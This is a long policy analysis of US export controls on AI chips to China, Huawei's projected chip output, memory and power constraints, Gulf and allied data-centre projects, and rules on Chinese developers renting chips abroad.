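The US has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia can't sell its Blackwell and Rubin chips there, but it can apply to sell the H200, an older chip with the same peak processing power as an H100 and more memory. President Trump agreed to this in December 2025. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, began judging applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia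 stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that Nvidia can send China no more than half as many chips as it ships to US customers, that an independent US laboratory must test the chips bound for China, and that the government collects a 25 percent tariff as they pass through the US.

The controls also apply to factories abroad. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, can't make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. But in 2024 Huawei obtained about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, according to Epoch AI's study of Huawei's plans. The rules for such orders have been stricter since 19 November 2026. Factories must presume that advanced chips from an unapproved designer are restricted, and they have fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final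 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026) presents the same rule mainly as a way to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely in third countries.

Export controls on chipmaking machines limit what Chinese factories can produce. Chip factories print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography, and China can't buy the machines that print the finest detail. SMIC, China's leading chip factory, uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

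Poorer machines also waste more silicon. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one:

fraction of pieces that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800 mm² pieces of silicon would work. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two pieces of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². At that defect rate, 18 percent of the 910C's pieces would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's. The 70 percent is an assumption, not SMIC's real yield, but the calculation explains why Huawei would give up processing power to get more working chips.

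The memory controls have the most immediate effect. For each word a model writes, the chip has to read the model's stored numbers from memory again, so a chip with slow memory spends most of its time waiting for data. If each step requires reading 100 GB, a chip can run up to 16 steps a second with memory that delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, and up to 40 with memory that delivers 4 terabytes. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of tiny wires. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron supply Nvidia. In December 2024 the US announced a ban on HBM sales to China, and Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in the last few months before it took effect. Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026.

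### Why few H200s have reached China

BIS has licensed sales of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records cited in Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Tencent got permission for all 150,000 it asked for, while Alibaba got permission for 75,000 of the about 950,000 it requested. The records don't list the chip models, but if most are H200s, the licences cover roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce in 2026.

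Very few of these chips have reached China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). BIS wasn't the main obstacle by then. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

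Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies in July that they could buy limited numbers to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips to run models. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company must keep most of its American allowance, up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

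The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. In the previous quarter, those sales were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, so the total for both quarters is little more than $3 billion. That would be less than $6,000 per chip, whereas an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 a year ago, or $37,500 per chip. Either Reuters's sources overstate the stockpile or Nvidia hasn't yet booked most of it as sales.

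Nvidia then suspended these sales. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang stepped down earlier that month, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200s to China and had left them out of its forecasts, but she didn't explain why. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused the chips even before that, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

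If the stockpile is as large as Reuters reports, Beijing has turned away about two-thirds as much compute as Huawei will make in all of 2026, despite strong demand. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial Chinese market, three times its price a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million yuan. The government seems willing to accept slower progress now so that Huawei and others have customers. That makes sense for a country that expects a long contest and doesn't trust American suppliers, but it would be a mistake if the next two years decide the race.

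Weaker American chips may matter more than the H200. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits, at list prices totalling more than $35 billion. If each card had only a quarter of an H100's processing power, 3 million would equal 750,000 H100e, not far below Huawei's output for the year. But the companies may not receive them all, and the cards are likely to be better at running models than at training them. Epoch AI considers a related card, the RTX Pro 6000, best suited to processing a user's prompt, a step that needs little memory speed.

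### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it made in 2025. It based the estimate on how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor. Huawei gives the 950PR a slower type of memory that China can already make in quantity, and reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT.

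Epoch AI then converts the chips into H100e by comparing their peak speeds. A 950 has about half an H100's processing power and a 910C about three-quarters, so the total can be rebuilt as follows:

| Chip | Memory source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
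| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and on paper each has nearly seven times the compute.

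More than two-fifths of Huawei's compute for 2026 depends on foreign memory, most of which it can't replace once its stockpile is gone. Some of Huawei's 910C chips may also contain TSMC processors, which a teardown found in last year's chips. The near-doubling of output in 2026 is therefore partly a one-off.

The estimate has a few weak points. The 750,000 chips with slower memory come from a press report of Huawei's plans, so they could be optimistic. The *Wall Street Journal* reported 1.5 million, but that was also Huawei's expectation, not independent confirmation. Epoch AI estimated the amount of smuggled memory from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result highly speculative. The estimate's largest assumptions are that China's main memory maker, CXMT, will reach its planned capacity only at the end of the year, and that a finished chip appears five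 months after work on the memory starts. Together these assumptions cut the number of chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Without them Huawei could make about 720,000 more 950DTs, which would raise its output to about 1.2 million H100e, still only 5 percent of Nvidia's.

Huawei, Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all design AI chips in China, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the compute the country produces. That puts China's total at about 1.1 million H100e. In America, Google designs its own chips alongside Nvidia, so the gap between the countries is probably at least as wide as the gap between Huawei and Nvidia.

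These figures suggest China's share of the world's AI compute will fall. The AI Futures Project estimated it at about 15 percent in 2024, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia chips designed to comply with the controls. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million of these chips that year, five times the number of Ascend 910Bs Huawei made. Domestic production now supplies less than 5 percent as much compute as Nvidia, so China needs large imports to keep its share.

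### Why memory is the limit now and chip performance will be later

Epoch AI breaks the gap between the companies into the memory each can get and the compute each pairs with a gigabyte of it:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte

The table counts only Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM, to show what the country could sustain without stockpiles or smuggling.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
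|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Huawei has so little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026 that better processors would hardly raise its output. The Chinese memory maker CXMT plans to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses. That will ease the shortage, but Nvidia's chips will meanwhile gain far more processing power per gigabyte of memory. Using Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce computing power equivalent to just under 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

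Huawei could also pair each gigabyte of memory with more compute, but it would need more silicon from SMIC, which can't make circuits much denser. Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. SMIC's next process adds only about 20 percent to transistor density, so most of the improvement would have to come from larger processors or more of them in each package. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

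The gap is smaller when measured by how fast the chips can read memory, which matters a great deal for running models. By this measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. The 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 for memory speed per dollar if Huawei charges about $20,000 for it. China could therefore do better at serving AI to users than its H100e total suggests, although Huawei's output would still be only a few percent of Nvidia's.

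Huawei hopes to get around the limits on lithography after 2030 by stacking layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China can buy most of the machines for joining the layers because export controls don't cover them. Huawei is trying the method in phones first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Yields will make this difficult because both layers have to work. If 70 percent of phone-sized pieces work, both layers work in about half of two-layer stacks. Epoch AI puts the figure at about 1 percent for 800 mm² pieces with the same defect rate. Huawei could do better by testing each piece before joining it, which some of the bonding machines allow. Nvidia will probably stack denser layers in 2028, two years before Huawei's Ascend chip.

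### What more memory would change

Smuggling helps Huawei most while memory is the main limit on its output. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, which would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price. Its output would rise from about 1 million H100e to about 11 million, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. But smuggling even a tenth as much would double the output that Huawei could get from domestic HBM, so enforcement still makes a large difference to China, even if it doesn't change which country leads.

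Faster domestic production would have similar effects. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and devote 30 percent of them to HBM, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but at most 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This estimate also depends on SMIC and the packaging firms keeping up, and on Huawei doubling the speed of its chips every generation.

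Chinese companies might also find ways to use less HBM. The 950PR already works without it, and new ways of designing and running models could reduce the need further. But Nvidia is also short of memory, so its customers would benefit from the same methods.

### How much electricity the chips need

Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how far abundant power can make up for weaker chips. It has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 7,700 older 910Bs, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). This section compares it with Colossus 2, an American site with Nvidia B200 and B300 chips (Epoch AI, 2026). Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre by power until Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle passed it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

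| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Kilowatts per H100e | 2.1 | 0.85 |

Horinger uses 18 percent as much power as Colossus 2 and has 7 percent as much compute, so it gets about 41 percent as much compute from each watt. Most of this gap comes from the chips. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 trillion operations a second for 700 watts and the B200 at 2,250 trillion for 1,000 watts, which makes the 910C 48 percent as efficient. The rest of the gap probably comes from networking and other equipment, or from errors in Epoch AI's estimates.

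Spare electricity can make up for Huawei's less efficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. At Horinger's efficiency, Huawei would need about 2.3 GW of IT power to match Colossus 2, which is 1.4 GW more than the American site uses. Inner Mongolia could probably supply that within a year. But Huawei would also need chips equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, about 15 months of its entire output at the 2026 rate.

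Horinger may become less efficient as it grows. Epoch AI expects a building with Ascend 950DTs to open there in early 2028 and add about 37,000 H100e for 135 MW, or 3.6 kilowatts per H100e. Part of the apparent decline comes from how H100e is calculated. An H100 runs twice as fast with shorter, 8-bit numbers, which the 950 can also use but the 910C can't. The conversion ignores this difference, so it favors the 910C. For running models with 8-bit numbers, the 950 would be an improvement over the 910C.

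Based on these figures for each type of chip, Huawei's 2026 output would need about 2.6 GW of IT power, or roughly 3 GW with cooling. At Horinger's present efficiency, it would need a little over 2 GW. Either total is less than 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2025, and 2 to 3 percent of the firm capacity it added.

If China can spare about 70 GW of constant power for new data centres by 2030, it could run between 16 and 28 million H100e of Huawei chips at these efficiencies, roughly 18 to 32 times Huawei's 2026 output. Even on Epoch AI's optimistic path for Chinese memory, the country wouldn't have that many chips until about 2030. Electricity wouldn't limit its AI computing before then, because it wouldn't have enough chips to use most of its spare power.

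An American shortage of the size estimated earlier wouldn't remove the gap either. If the US gets 55 percent of the compute that Nvidia ships in 2026, as Morgan Stanley's forecast of the US share of world computing would suggest, it will receive nearly 13 million H100e. If 40 percent of that sat idle for lack of power, the top of the range for 2028, about 7.6 million H100e would still be running, seven times what Chinese chipmakers produce. The shortage would have to idle about nine in ten new American chips to bring the two countries level on this measure. The contest could still be closer if China pooled its chips in one project, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario.

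### Linking weaker chips into larger systems

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. In Nvidia's cabinets of 72 chips, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend chips across 16 cabinets, using optical cables between cabinets. ChinaTalk found that this system does nearly twice the calculation of an Nvidia cabinet on about four times the power.

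Larger systems are harder to use well. Huawei planned to ship one with 8,192 chips by the end of 2026 and another with 15,488 a year later. It can't connect every chip in these systems to every other at full speed, so it arranges the chips in layers, with the fastest links between neighbours. Congestion can slow data crossing the system, so programmers have to assign work that exchanges a lot of data to nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published figures that show how much speed is lost.

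This design suits the many recent models that use a "mixture of experts", in which the model has many specialised parts and sends each word to only a few of them. A large system can spread the parts over more chips, so each chip has less to store and run. The chips then exchange huge numbers of messages, but Huawei says 96 percent of them are only two bytes long, so how much data each link can carry matters less than how quickly the chips can send and receive each message.

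Each of Huawei's systems uses 8,192 chips, so the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would fill 39 of them, leaving none for anyone else. Each system would have the computing power of about 4,100 H100s, so Huawei would need roughly 270 to match Colossus 2.

DeepSeek's planned site at Ulanqab would test this approach at a larger scale. The Next Web has reported that DeepSeek intends to order many Huawei chips for it. After cooling, a 1 GW site could power roughly 250,000 to 400,000 H100e, between a quarter and a third of what Colossus 2 has now. Filling it would take between a quarter and half of Huawei's 2026 output. China could supply that many chips if the government or Huawei put DeepSeek ahead of other buyers. The site would then be one of the largest in the country, though American sites will also have grown by the time it opens.

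### Training models on Chinese chips

Companies find it easier to run finished models on Huawei chips than to train new ones. Training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, so one failure can stall the others. Nvidia's software for this, CUDA, is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN, and many more programmers have used and corrected CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

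Some Chinese companies have reported training language models on domestic chips. In January 2024 the speech-technology company iFlytek released Spark 3.5, reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and a year later it released Spark X1, which works through problems step by step. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that such models were exceptions, and that developers had trained more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware. They also found that Huawei's disclosed training runs used several thousand chips, compared with hundreds of thousands for frontier runs. Epoch AI wrote more recently that Chinese developers use domestic chips increasingly often but still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

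Software problems reduce the compute that developers get from Ascend chips. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C performed at about 60 percent of an H100, compared with 76 percent on paper. If the same loss applied to every Ascend chip, Huawei's 880,000 H100e for 2026 would amount to about 700,000 in use, or 3 percent of Nvidia's output.

This software disadvantage could shrink faster than the hardware gap. Much of Nvidia's lead in software comes from leading developers, who push its chips to their limits and report problems. Chinese developers are short of compute, so they have a strong incentive to do the same for Huawei. Many also publish their models, so Huawei can study them and design chips to suit them. But better software can only raise the output of the chips that exist. Recovering the entire loss in DeepSeek's tests would add about a quarter to the useful compute of Huawei's chips, while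 the production gap is 25-fold.

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted after the 2022 controls towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and making them more efficient to run. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy American limits. The study can't show that the controls caused the shift, because interest in these methods might have grown anyway. American developers can also adopt most of the methods as soon as Chinese developers publish them and apply them to more chips, so the methods help China keep up more than they help it overtake the United States.

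### Selling idle American chips to China

An American power shortage would create a new argument for selling chips to China, which could run the ones American companies lacked the power to use. Huang argued for years that keeping Nvidia out of China would mainly help its Chinese competitors, and the case for sales would look stronger if chips were piling up in American warehouses. The January rule forbids exports that reduce the supply for American customers, but that condition would be easy to meet if those customers couldn't power any more chips.

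There is little sign of a chip surplus so far. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule on renting chips abroad might cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of revenue next year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total sales because so many customers were waiting for chips such as Rubin. As long as that is true, if a company delays its order because it lacks power, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else.

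Older chips are more likely to become surplus. With performance per watt improving by about 40 percent a year, a three-year-old chip does only a little more than a third as much per watt as a new one. An American company with a fixed supply of power would benefit from replacing its H100s and H200s, and a Chinese company would want them, since an H100 still does about 30 percent more per watt than a 910C. But the current licence terms cap sales of new H200s to China at half of what American customers buy, so if those customers stopped buying the H200, the cap would fall to zero unless BIS also counted past shipments.

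The commercial argument for selling chips to China conflicts with the reason for having controls. Suppose that American companies own 10 million H100e but can power only 8 million, while China adds 1.1 million of its own. The American lead is about seven to one. If the US sells the idle 2 million to China, which can power them, China has 3.1 million and the lead falls to less than three to one, even though America's own computing hasn't changed. The worse the power shortage, the more the US would earn from selling the chips and the more of its lead it would give away. Running the chips in friendly countries would earn money without the same loss.

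Politics in both countries also hinders the chip sales. More than 30 percent of the chips that BIS approved were for companies on a Pentagon list of firms linked to the Chinese military, which has angered members of Congress. Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the détente between the two governments. If Beijing reversed its position on the H200s in Hong Kong and Washington let them through, Chinese developers could gain about 600,000 H100e as fast as they could install the chips, which would need less than 1 GW of power.

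## Whether the computing would move to other countries

A power shortage in the United States limits how many chips can run there, but not how many chips American companies can own. These companies can put their chips wherever they find electricity, so they are short of power only if they can't get enough at home and abroad combined.

A developer can benefit from foreign power without training any models abroad. Suppose it wants 6 GW, half for training and half for running finished models for customers, but can get only 4 GW in the US. If it builds 2 GW abroad to serve some customers, it can use 3 GW in the US for all its training and the other 1 GW for the remaining customers. Distance is not a major obstacle, since a signal can travel from New York to Abu Dhabi and back in about 110 milliseconds.

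### Projects in the Gulf

The largest overseas project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which the Emirati AI company G42 leads with American partners. G42 is building the first phase, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion and says the first 200 MW should open in 2026. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* describes those 200 MW as nearly finished. The other 4 GW of the campus is still only planned.

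The campus is to run on nuclear, gas and solar power. At full size it could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE uses now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The government can order state-owned utilities to serve it first. That helps explain why, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate, a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the UAE, compared with 24 in the US. But the Gulf countries together generate only about 800 TWh a year, less than a fifth of the American total. They could host several campuses of this size, but they would need many more power plants to host most of the American industry's growth.

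The US used to block most large chip sales to the Gulf for fear that the chips would end up in China. In 2025 it authorised the UAE and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each, according to WSJ's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). If each chip needs 1.8 to 3.3 kilowatts, the range in Morgan Stanley's estimates for Nvidia's Rubin, 35,000 chips would use at most 120 MW, too little to fill the first part of Stargate UAE. In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for the UAE government, G42 and American companies operating there, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to the chips.

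Other countries in the region are following. In November the US approved the sale of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres there, and the rest to QAI, the state's AI company. Nvidia's partners plan to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030. On the same assumptions, Qatar's chips would need 0.5 to 1 GW and Israel's 0.4 to 0.7 GW.

### What the war in Iran has changed

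American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after Iran hit the company's data centres there. In April Iran's armed forces released a video identifying Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

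Construction has continued anyway, and an executive at a state-owned AI company told El Colombiano that work "never stopped". But Reuters reports that officials have been revising the rest of the plan. Its sources expect the remaining 4 GW to be spread around the country instead of built on one campus. Some of it may go underground or inside mountains, with air defences. Scattered sites are harder to destroy, but each needs its own power supply and cooling, and a developer would have to split its largest training runs between them. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Reuters couldn't establish how the changes would affect the cost or the timetable.

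Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war's effect on a 100 MW data centre. They estimate that, without a war, the data centre would be worth 3.5 percent more over its lifetime in the UAE than in the US.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
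| Value compared with a US site | −1.7% | −7.8% |

Even the prolonged war might not deter a company that is struggling to get power at home. An American site that opens a year late loses about 5.5 percent of its value, so a site in the UAE would be worth only about 2 percent less than the delayed American one.

The insurance figures may be too low, though. The paper cites an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. If that is a yearly price, it is five times the rate in the paper's prolonged-war scenario, and insuring all of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year. Insurers have also reduced how much they will cover.

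### How much of the American shortfall they could cover by 2028

The shortfall estimated earlier was 10 to 40 percent of the computing that companies plan to add in the US by 2028, with 25 percent as the best guess. If the need is 97 GW, that is about 10 to 39 GW, with a best guess of 24 GW. The projects in the Gulf and Israel are small by comparison:

| Project | Full size (GW) | Plausible by the end of 2028 (GW) |
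|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 1 | 0.6–1 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi project | 4 | 0–1 |
| Qatar | 0.5–1 | 0.3–1 |
| Israel | 0.4–0.7 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Total | about 6–7 | about 1–3.5 |

The last column is a rough judgement. A new phase in the UAE approved in January 2027 would open around November 2028 if it took the usual 22 months, and a six-month delay from the war would push it into 2029.

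Companies are also building AI data centres outside the US and China. The inventory by Xie and colleagues implies that capacity there will reach about 10.7 GW by 2030, up from at most 4.6 GW in 2024. The United Kingdom has the largest share, at 1.4 GW. The true total is probably higher, as with the inventory's figure for China, but some of this capacity will belong to companies that aren't American.

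Much of the overseas capacity wouldn't reduce the American shortfall. In estimating what the US needs, Morgan Stanley already assumes that 45 percent of the world's computing will be in other countries. Stargate UAE is probably part of that 45 percent, in which case it wouldn't reduce the shortfall. Only capacity beyond what companies already meant to build abroad would help, and the bank expects about 5 GW of that through 2028, all in Asia. A reasonable range is 3 to 8 GW, which allows for some more in the Gulf and Europe and for some of the Asian sites opening late.

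That would cover between an eighth and a third of a 24 GW shortfall, at least 30 percent of a 10 GW shortfall, and at most a fifth of a 39 GW one. Individual developers could gain much more relative to their needs. A 1 GW site abroad is larger than Colossus 2, so one or two such sites could make up for a delayed American campus.

### Model weights and host governments

A trained model consists of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that the developer sets during training. A company running a model in Abu Dhabi must keep a copy of the weights there, even if it trained the model in Texas. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. A thief who copied the weights would need only enough chips to run the model, and wouldn't have to pay for the chips or electricity used to train it.

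Companies can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights and decrypting them only inside the chips, by letting very few people near the equipment, or by serving only older models from abroad. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to most countries, but the government never enforced it. The export rule of November 2026 formally rescinded it, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Security therefore depends largely on the companies and on any terms Washington negotiates with each host country.

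Host governments can also influence developers without stealing anything. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and that funds in the region are discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The UAE government could end up as OpenAI's landlord, power supplier, customer and investor. OpenAI would then find it hard to refuse its requests, such as for priority access to new models.

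Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare host countries to the oil producers in OPEC. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure would have leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch that infrastructure off. The Abu Dhabi project would reach that level at its full 5 GW, about 5 percent of the 100 GW that Epoch AI expects AI data centres to use worldwide in 2030. Washington has leverage too, because the UAE needs American chips and updated models, but Washington gave some of it up in July, when it stopped requiring a licence for each shipment.

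### Building among allies

Phillips-Robins and his Carnegie colleagues want American companies to build mainly in allied democracies. Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has plenty of sun. Spreading sites among these countries would limit the damage from an attack on any one of them, and might weaken local opposition because no country's voters would have to accept all the data centres. The Carnegie group also argues that allies who host American AI would have less reason to make their own arrangements with China.

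The difficulty is that new data centres abroad take years to complete. The paper estimates that a large one takes about 34 months in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, not counting the search for land and early planning permission. A British site approved in January 2027 would open around November 2029. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together also appear to have less computing power than Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Allied countries could matter a lot in the 2030s, but by 2028 they can contribute only what companies are already building, unless governments speed up approvals. The paper recommends faster approvals but not subsidies, which it describes as a waste of money for such a profitable industry.

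The main objection to building in many countries is that it spreads control of frontier AI. The authors accept that host countries would have a substantial say over which safety tests a model must pass, what values it reflects and how people may use it, and they see this as a reason for allies to take part. But the weights could also be stolen from more places, and more governments could demand access to them, which is a concern for anyone who thinks the most capable models are dangerous. An international agreement to inspect or pause frontier training would need more countries to cooperate.

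On the other hand, keeping everything in the US would also be risky, because it would leave control with one government and a few companies. The objection also matters less if companies train new models at home and run only models they have already released abroad. That would still free up American power for training while giving host countries little control over frontier AI.

### Chinese developers renting chips abroad

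Chinese developers go abroad for chips rather than power. A data centre in Malaysia can offer them Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import.

American rules long required exporters to get a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to a company headquartered in China wherever it operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But a company from any other country could buy the chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese developer.

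Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of a chip's computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, less than a thousandth of the compute at Colossus 2. The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among small sites. It also covers firms that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. Operators who already rent to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can also fall under the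 rule if their operator starts renting them to Chinese companies.

BIS will judge applications under the rule case by case and could approve many of them. The rule also exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to choose videos for TikTok, and an inspector might struggle to tell whether it also used them to train a language model. Exporters must treat a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a warning sign. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

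#### How much compute China gets this way

Nobody has published a reliable total for the AI computing that Chinese companies use abroad. They lease about 4 GW of data centre capacity there, some of it for ordinary websites and video. If a quarter to a half of that capacity runs AI chips, at roughly 1 kilowatt per H100e, they have about 1 to 2 million H100e abroad. Huawei would need between one and a little over two years to make that much at its 2026 rate.

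BIS refused applications from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026) on the news aggregator HeadTopics. If the chips were H200s, that would be 1.1 million H100e, about as much as all Chinese chipmakers will produce in 2026. If they were as powerful as the average Nvidia chip sold this year, that would be more than 4 million H100e.

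Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year, which implies a similar number. If each chip and its networking bring in about $50,000, that is 900,000 to 1.2 million chips. Without the rule, renting abroad might therefore have given Chinese developers one to four times as much new compute each year as Chinese factories do. Even 4 million H100e of Nvidia's newest chips would need only about 3.4 GW, which China could easily supply at home. So how strictly BIS enforces the rule matters much more to Chinese developers than how many power plants China builds.

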